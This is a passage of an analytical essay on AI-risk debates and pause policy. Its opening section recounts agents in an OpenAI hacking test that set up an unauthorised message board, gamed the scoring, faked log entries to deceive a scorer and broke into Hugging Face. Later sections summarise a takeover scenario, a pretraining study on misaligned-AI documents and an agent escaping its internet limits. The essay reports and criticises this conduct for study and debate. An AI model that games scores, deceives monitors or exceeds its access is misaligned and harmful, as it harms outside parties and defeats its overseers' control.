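### The Hugging Face incident

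In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, which means they could carry out a series of actions on a computer. Each task gave an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated.

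*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent with an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board on 8 July. About 1,200 agents used it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The investigators, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

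Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they tried to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to ruin their own attempts if this would give the group information. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, an agent had faked entries so that it seemed to run one command while it ran another, though only in small tests.

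The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. One found login details exposed on the internet, then a way to get files out of the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined in, including more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board while the attack was spreading. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group.

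The incident refutes Andreessen's claim that AI can't turn harmful because it wants nothing. Whether or not the agents wanted anything, they pursued a high score against their instructions and broke into a company that had no part in the test. They didn't need malice to do this. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The incident also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, since these models recognised that the attack was wrong and carried it out anyway.

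The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a test score, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When Hugging Face shut them out, some waited, and one posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the enormous records. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

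Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, sees the incident as a major step towards disaster. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier and feels that AI has now come more than half of the way to a full takeover. In her account of how the rest could happen, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden operation, draw in newer and more capable models, and weaken the security systems that might expose them. They come to control the company as it hands over more of its work, and governments may by then depend on its AI. The July agents showed the cooperation and ambition this would take, but not that they could stay hidden for months or overpower a government, so "more than half" is more a judgement about motives than a measurement of danger.

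Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, argues for optimism by comparing the test to crashing cars after removing the seat belts and airbags. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models had reduced safeguards, so the comparison is fair up to a point, but it leaves out that the models got out of the test environment and harmed an outside party. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a newspaper column on the website of VUB, her university in Brussels, blames serious technical blunders, including the weaknesses in the isolated environment, and thinks talk of human-like agents protects OpenAI from scrutiny.

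OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. The agents' behaviour is just as worrying despite the blunders, because companies will keep making such mistakes, and a model that exploits every gap it finds is dangerous unless everyone who runs it is careful every time.

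### Past panics over technology

Andreessen also argues from history. In the a16z essay he says that every important technology, including electric light, cars, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic. He refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions.

A list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the warnings that came true. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common kind of asbestos about a century later. Cars are an odd item on Andreessen's list, since about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year and he hopes AI will prevent such deaths. He could fairly cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich in reply, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but on a much smaller scale,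 and food production outpaced population growth. To compare the two kinds of case fairly, someone would have to list warnings without knowing how they turned out.

A further problem for this argument is that if any technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. The record of technologies we have survived is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. Suppose 20 major technologies had each carried an independent 14 percent chance of ending humanity. People would still have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving all 20, which is roughly the threshold below which scientists usually reject a hypothesis. With 100 technologies, the same test would rule out only risks above about 3 percent each.

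The technologies also differ. We don't need statistics to know that radio sets were never likely to kill everyone, because nobody can describe how they would. When the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues calculated how quickly the burning air would lose heat, rather than relying on the record of earlier explosives. They concluded correctly that the fire could not sustain itself. Such calculations can be wrong, however. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for superintelligence, even a flawed one.

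### Predictions that people can check

Andreessen calls the warnings unscientific and asks how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. No one can safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but the reasoning behind it also leads to predictions about weaker systems, and people have been able to check some of those.

The warnings have done well at predicting how AI misbehaves. Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, and other researchers warned that AI would exploit any gap between its score and what people intended. The July agents sought unauthorized access to raise their scores. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that this kind of event has gone from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened".

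Other warnings have proved less accurate. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about tumours comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligence that follows the instruction to cure cancer without understanding what people meant. Today's language models usually understand such instructions well. Björkegren (2025) recalls in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, partly out of concern about influence campaigns. The full model came out later that year and did no comparable damage. Björkegren also quotes Yudkowsky, who called open-sourcing AI "just sheer catastrophe". Open-weight models have since become a standard part of the market, without catastrophe so far.

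People who gave these warnings understood some of the ways AI goes wrong, but several overestimated the harm early models would do. Andreessen's prediction that people would control AI like any other machine should also be checked against what has happened. An AI's attack on Hugging Face is evidence against it.

We can estimate how much such an event should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives the catastrophe argument a 5 percent chance of being right, and thinks an incident like July's was three times as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to about 14 percent. That is a big change, though the person should still think the argument is probably wrong.

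Cotra also thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months of her post, or by about the end of February 2027. If companies let outsiders test for this ability, the results could clearly disprove her forecast.

### What markets expect

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict doom to say whether they are "short the market", meaning that they have bet on falling prices. He thinks that if well-informed people expected a catastrophe, some of them would trade on that belief and prices would move.

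Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. As Björkegren explains, people have less reason to save if they expect to be extremely rich or dead, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. In a simple textbook model,

r = ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly additional income loses its value. If p rises from zero to 2 percent, r rises by 2 percentage points. If γ is 1 and growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, r rises by 8 points.

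Chow and colleagues found that real long-term interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect more growth. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) had similarly argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world, interest rates and asset prices would reflect it.

An accelerationist can't use low interest rates as evidence against doom alone, because they would also be evidence against the economic boom that Andreessen says AI may bring, possibly the most dramatic in history. Share prices further complicate the argument. According to the 2023 appendix, companies that own or supply AI would become more valuable if investors took transformative AI seriously, and Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

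Interest rates are also too imprecise a measure to reveal some risks that would justify a good deal of caution. A 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade amounts to 82 million expected deaths, but it would raise rates by only about 0.1 percentage points. Rates often move by more than that within a month for unrelated reasons.

Extinction is hard to profit from because nobody can collect the winnings afterwards. Someone who expects it could borrow money and spend it now, since she would never have to repay if the world ended before the loan was due. Suppose she sees a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years and takes a ten-year loan at a real interest rate of 5 percent. Allowing for the chance that she never repays, her expected cost is about 2.7 percent a year. But she must repay in full if the world survives, which she thinks is four times as likely as extinction. She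 could instead bet that long-term bonds will fall, which would pay if other investors became alarmed before any catastrophe, but she could lose money for years while she waited. A few people with good reasons to expect disaster would therefore have little incentive to bet much on it, and could do little to move the market if they did.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for the effect by measuring how American bond yields moved around the release of leading AI models, and found that yields fell. According to Björkegren, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together appear to have left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this could mean that investors cut their estimate of the yearly chance of either doom or extreme abundance by 3 percentage points. Taken literally, this means investors had started with an estimate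 of at least 3 percent a year, or about 26 percent over a decade. That would be strange, because better AI would have made investors think AI was less likely to change the world.

Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases, about half of them open-weight models. Bond yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around a typical closed release and rose by roughly 0.1 points around a typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasters' predictions of when AGI would arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit from each model, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Bond yields are weak evidence for either side until someone can explain why open and closed models should have opposite effects on the chance of catastrophe.

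### Who gains from the warnings

Andreessen's theory of "Baptists and Bootleggers" comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators. Yandle introduced it in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Yandle added that they succeed more easily when sincere people give a respectable reason for the regulation.

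In a well-known case from American air pollution law, Congress in 1977 in effect required new coal power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted clean air, and eastern mining interests wanted to protect their sales of high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have been cheaper, but the mining companies' motives did not make the smoke less harmful. The theory is a good reason to read an AI bill closely and ask whether small companies could comply, but it can't show whether the danger is real.

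Andreessen still gives motives much weight. He suggests that some people who build AI and warn about it are claiming credit for the importance of their work, and that anyone paid to spread alarm is probably a "bootlegger", someone who supports restrictions out of self-interest. Suspicion is reasonable when a company's warning would also hold back its competitors, a charge that the investor David Sacks and Vice President JD Vance made in September 2026. If a company would give the same warning whether or not it believed it, we learn nothing from the warning and have no new reason to think AI is safe.

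Some people who warn about AI have given up a job or risked money. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. A desire for money doesn't explain what these two did, though sincere people can still be mistaken.

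Investors in AI, including Andreessen's firm, have interests too. Molly White, in Citation Needed, asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of Silicon Valley's philosophies and discovered that their own wealth was indefensible. After the July attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as good for safety while governments face pressure to restrict them. Yandle's theory therefore also applies to campaigns against regulation, since many programmers sincerely believe in open software and Nvidia sells more chips if more people can run AI.

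### Whether warnings make AI worse

Guillaume Verdon argues that doom narratives help bring about what they describe. This resembles what Nick Land called hyperstition, a fiction that makes itself real. It could plausibly happen with language models, because the text they learn from includes stories and research papers about AI that betrays people.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved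 badly in one version and well in the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to itself instead of to the developers. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

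| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row of results is the best evidence for Verdon, because it suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed about 9 percent of the main training text, including fictional passages about evil robots and other hostile non-human minds, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from serious warnings.

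Adding more documents about AI behaving badly had a small effect, and none on the questions that the documents did not cover. The resulting score of 51 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from random choice, so it is little evidence of a consistent preference for misaligned behaviour. After the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe, the model trained on the extra documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because the earlier exposure made bad behaviour easier to train away. Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding such documents had a lasting bad effect. All these results come from multiple-choice answers by a small model, which may not predict how a frontier agent would use real tools.

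The good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted. After the further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average. Developers who worry about doom narratives can therefore add good examples to the training data, with little loss of ability and without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.

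Verdon's claim also conflicts with other accelerationist arguments. If stories about hostile AI can make an AI hostile, then AI can become hostile without being alive, and developers may cause this by accident through their choice of training data. That is a reason to take the danger more seriously.

### What experts estimate

Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was a 5 or 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

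Individual estimates vary even more. Hinton said in late 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, which may include outcomes short of extinction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 percent. The surveys predate the Hugging Face incident. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check any of these numbers against.

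The experts seem to largely agree on how bad extinction would be. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast for 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The disagreements came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, though podcast guests are not a representative sample. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as problems appear, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that people would get no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they mainly disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. More evidence could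 in principle settle a disagreement of this kind.

The case for a pause depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to break even. No delay could do that at LeCun's estimate, because the total risk is smaller than that. The year would have to remove almost a fifth of the risk at the superforecasters' estimate, but only about a seventieth at 5 percent. Someone who accepts the 5 percent estimate and still opposes a pause would have to argue that it would remove less than a seventieth of the risk.

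## Whether slowing down would work

Premise 6 supplies an argument of that kind. A pause that didn't hold would remove very little risk, and one that let a worse developer take the lead would add some. For years people could argue about this only in the abstract, but in 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories called for slower development, and two of those laboratories paused some of their work.

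### Preparing to slow down, and slowing down

More than 1,200 AI workers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. He also reproduces a count suggesting that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff.

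The signatories wanted a way to agree on a slower pace, and to check that everyone keeps to it, in case slowing down becomes necessary. None of them asked anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether it will ever be necessary, because he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan.

Most objections to a pause don't apply to this request, since the preparations require little and don't slow development. But Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* points out that the request still relies on the claims that laboratories are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it down is a good response. Someone who expects governments to misuse the option can reject the last claim and oppose even the preparations. *AI pause the case for ASAP* objects instead that waiting is risky, because slowing down takes time and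 nobody can stop at the exact moment when stopping becomes important. A pause now would also make a later one easier to get, since people would have seen that pauses can happen.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

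His plan had three steps. Laboratories would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks slowing down made little sense at the time of the 2023 letter, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

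On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a laboratory that trained a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

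Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from expanding the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continued. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones, though safety research is exempt.

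OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In August, Axios reported that the company had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. By late November OpenAI had released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These pauses are too short to show what a year's delay would do, but they disprove the claim that a commercial laboratory can't stop at all.

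### Why a laboratory might not stop alone

The replies to Amodei's first essay came within hours. Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump: "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Sacks said that nothing prevents laboratories from slowing down or deciding not to build superintelligence, and he thought that demanding their preferred regulation in return would look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse". Senator John Cornyn agreed that developers are free to slow down, but added that their competitors, including America's adversaries, won't.

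Cornyn's addition explains why Sacks's advice is hard to follow. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning the lead is worth 10, and if both make the same choice they get 5 each. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both hold back, 30 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would give the same pattern. The table shows A's average result after subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe. B's results are the same with the roles swapped.

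| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's result if a catastrophe costs it 10 | A's result if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10% | 4 | 1 |
| Races | Holds back | 30% | 7 | −2 |
| Holds back | Races | 30% | −3 | −12 |
| Races | Races | 40% | 1 | −11 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10, A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back.

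If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 40, A should hold back if B does and race if B races. Reassuring each laboratory that the other will hold back then matters more than punishing one that races. If the loss is above 50, A should hold back whatever B does.

Sacks therefore has a point against anyone who says that AI will probably kill everyone and keeps building it. For such a person the cost should be far above 50. Amodei answers that a careful laboratory makes the whole industry safer because competitors copy its practices to attract staff and customers, so leaving the race could raise the risk. That may be true, but every laboratory can use the same argument to justify continuing. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the leaders of the top laboratories each believe that they alone can handle the power well. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*,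 has met people in the industry who want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

The table also weakens the argument from motives. A laboratory that cares only about its own results would still rather get 4 than 1, so it, like a sincere laboratory, has a reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

### What checking would change

A promise to hold back is worth little if breaking it yields 7. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other laboratory to start racing too. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 7 if not, an average of 7 − 6d. Keeping the promise yields 4, so cheating is the worse choice once inspectors catch more than half of all cheats. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 40, A needs less assurance and should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 4 chance that B will.

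Governments faced the problem of verifying a pause when they tried to stop nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without any agreed inspections, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The treaty they signed in 1963 has lasted much longer. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections.

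By that standard, a limit on giant training runs looks feasible, since they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Better algorithms also matter a great deal, but work on them is harder to detect because a few people can do it with ordinary office equipment. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants laboratories to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and safety methods are ready.

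Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could see some of this research. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that laboratories have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has suggested another check, tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of a text. If perplexity falls more slowly, progress has probably slowed. However, the company would have to let someone else run the test.

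Anthropic's delay shows how far the industry still is from slowdowns that outsiders can verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the real one. The delay is probably real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But another laboratory deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence.

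Even laboratories that trust each other may not be free to agree to a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four schemes under which developers would pause when tests find dangerous abilities. Developers would pause only because of public pressure in the first, by mutual agreement in the second, through a shared auditor in the third, and because the law requires it in the fourth. The paper identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may agree on. Amodei likewise says that some kinds of coordination need government support. That support may be slow to come. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Congress to take more interest when Democrats take control in January, but says the White House may respond coolly.

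Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a conditional pause, in which a company stops work on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows. In the example where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10, suppose the company gives up on the pause after a tenth of the race. It loses about 0.4 if the others ignore it and gains 3 if they join, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance that they join is above 12 percent. Irving admits that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which they are not used to doing.

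There is little sign so far that others would follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours, but it proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become rather than a delay.

### If China keeps going

Trump told reporters in September that America was ahead of China in AI and should stay ahead, adding that "whoever wins with AI wins". Beijing also rejected Amodei's proposal, understandably, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its best chips out of China. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

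ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed answer to Trump. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Chinese laboratories stay this close partly by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and pick up techniques and training data that American companies have already paid to develop. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half.

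These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the American lead a slowdown would remove. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half of their computing power, their 13-month lead would shrink to about 10 months. If distillation still offset 6.5 months of that, about three months would remain. Giving up three quarters would eliminate the lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because American laboratories often hold back their best models before release, and concludes that moderate restrictions would reduce the lead but not eliminate it.

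Delaying releases would narrow the American lead over China even less. If American companies keep each model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap hardly changes. But that doesn't slow the development of more capable models, which continues inside the laboratories.

All this depends on the estimate for distillation, which rests on little evidence and may soon be out of date. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, the United States could sustain a longer slowdown. The figures also leave out the risk of theft. Christiano thinks that if a laboratory built a very powerful system and then held it back, there is a good chance the system would be stolen. A pause with weak security could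 then give China the model that the pause was meant to protect, which is a reason to improve security first, as Anthropic says it is doing.

Trump is therefore probably right about a complete stop. American laboratories would use up their lead in well under a year. His argument is weaker when applied to a waiting period of a few months, especially one that covers only the use of new models in AI research. Six weeks, which Amodei himself calls "very substantial", is about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

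A few months' delay might not help. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes laboratories stopping alone without a plan for what happens if the race continues. If a worldwide pause proves impossible, he would have the most safety-minded laboratories pause together for as long as their lead lasts and spend that time on alignment with the help of very advanced AI. He calls this plan dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead over China. He wants the United States to pause at once, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

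Lifland thinks the China argument makes a treaty necessary, while accelerationists usually treat it as a reason to give up on one. Who is right depends on whether China would keep an agreement, which neither government has tested.

### A winter or a sudden jump

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong essay published the same day as Amodei's second essay, makes a different case against pausing. It attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and growing investment, with investment accounting for most of the recent speed. Fast progress attracts investors, whose money keeps progress fast. If a pause broke this cycle, investors would withdraw and might not return for a long time. The essay concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", like the periods after the booms of the 1960s and 1980s when funding for AI became scarce.

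Investors are nervous. In November the market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. A 20-year AI winter would also be a serious loss, because some 1.2 billion people would die during it at the present rate, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

But wolajacy's claim that a pause is worse than a moderate risk of extinction holds only if the pause is almost permanent, and both earlier AI winters ended. Biologists paused some experiments with recombined DNA in 1974, then resumed them under new safety rules, and a biotechnology industry soon followed. In 2014 the United States stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous, and it started again in 2017. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as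 good as its supporters say. She compares the worry that a pause would never end to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again.

But bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, so permanent pauses do happen. Human cloning has few customers, while AI has hundreds of millions of users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies. I expect AI to look more like biotechnology than human cloning, though an agency set up to enforce a worldwide ban might change that.

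The length of the pause also matters. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day its six-week delay became news. Tech Trenches doesn't attribute the rise to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors did not panic over a delay of that length.

The opposite worry is that progress would restart too fast. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among common objections to slowing down, the idea that faster work now may mean smoother progress overall. During a pause on training, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. Suppose these would normally allow the largest training run to grow fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, the first new run could be 16 times larger than the last one. People would then face a much more capable model without having studied the models in between, and in the worst case it would arrive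 no later than if nobody had paused.

The nuclear moratorium ended somewhat like this. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb anyone has ever tested.

A government could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps. If it allowed a fourfold increase each year after the pause, development would follow its old path two years late. But the unused chips would remain, and a company that broke the rules could leap ahead by a factor of 16 instead of four, so the authorities would have to watch more closely than before. Slowing down without stopping causes much less of this trouble, because very few unused chips pile up during a 90-day wait between generations.

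A pause is also unlikely to cause both a severe AI winter and a large jump in capabilities when development resumes. If investors fled, factories would make fewer chips, so developers would have less hardware to restart with.

### Who would control the pace

Enforcing a slowdown would give somebody power over AI. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the big laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep others out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the plan "a cartel by any other name" because it would let a few dominant companies bend competition law and set standards for everyone. The investor Bill Gurley objects that Anthropic is too close to METR and Redwood Research,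 the groups Amodei suggested as evaluators.

Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, concedes much of this in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Any such scheme lets some group of people steer part of the world's future, and he thinks there are good reasons to worry about that. He still wants a well-designed scheme because he thinks humans may lose control altogether without one.

How serious the problem is depends on the rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier holds back the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up, so a cartel would be unlikely to want one. Common standards are more worrying. If the leading companies write them together, exempt from competition law, they could easily include requirements that only they can afford. A worldwide ban needs the most power. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require an agency to monitor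 ever smaller clusters of chips as algorithms improved.

Some safeguards are fairly obvious. Laboratories should not choose or pay their own evaluators, small companies should be exempt, and emergency powers should expire unless a legislature renews them. Buterin's plan for a pause button splits control among three international bodies so that no single body holds it. Amodei wants federal law to let states go further and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, so that the regulator would not be the only check. These safeguards don't guarantee good officials, but leaving the pace of AI development to the market does not spread power evenly either. If one company built a superintelligence first, its managers would have more power than any regulator.

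### Accelerationists who would slow the frontier

Some people who want more technology have come to favour pacing. Ten days after Amodei's first essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The subtitle adapts a saying popular among American soldiers, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast", which means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time than they saved.

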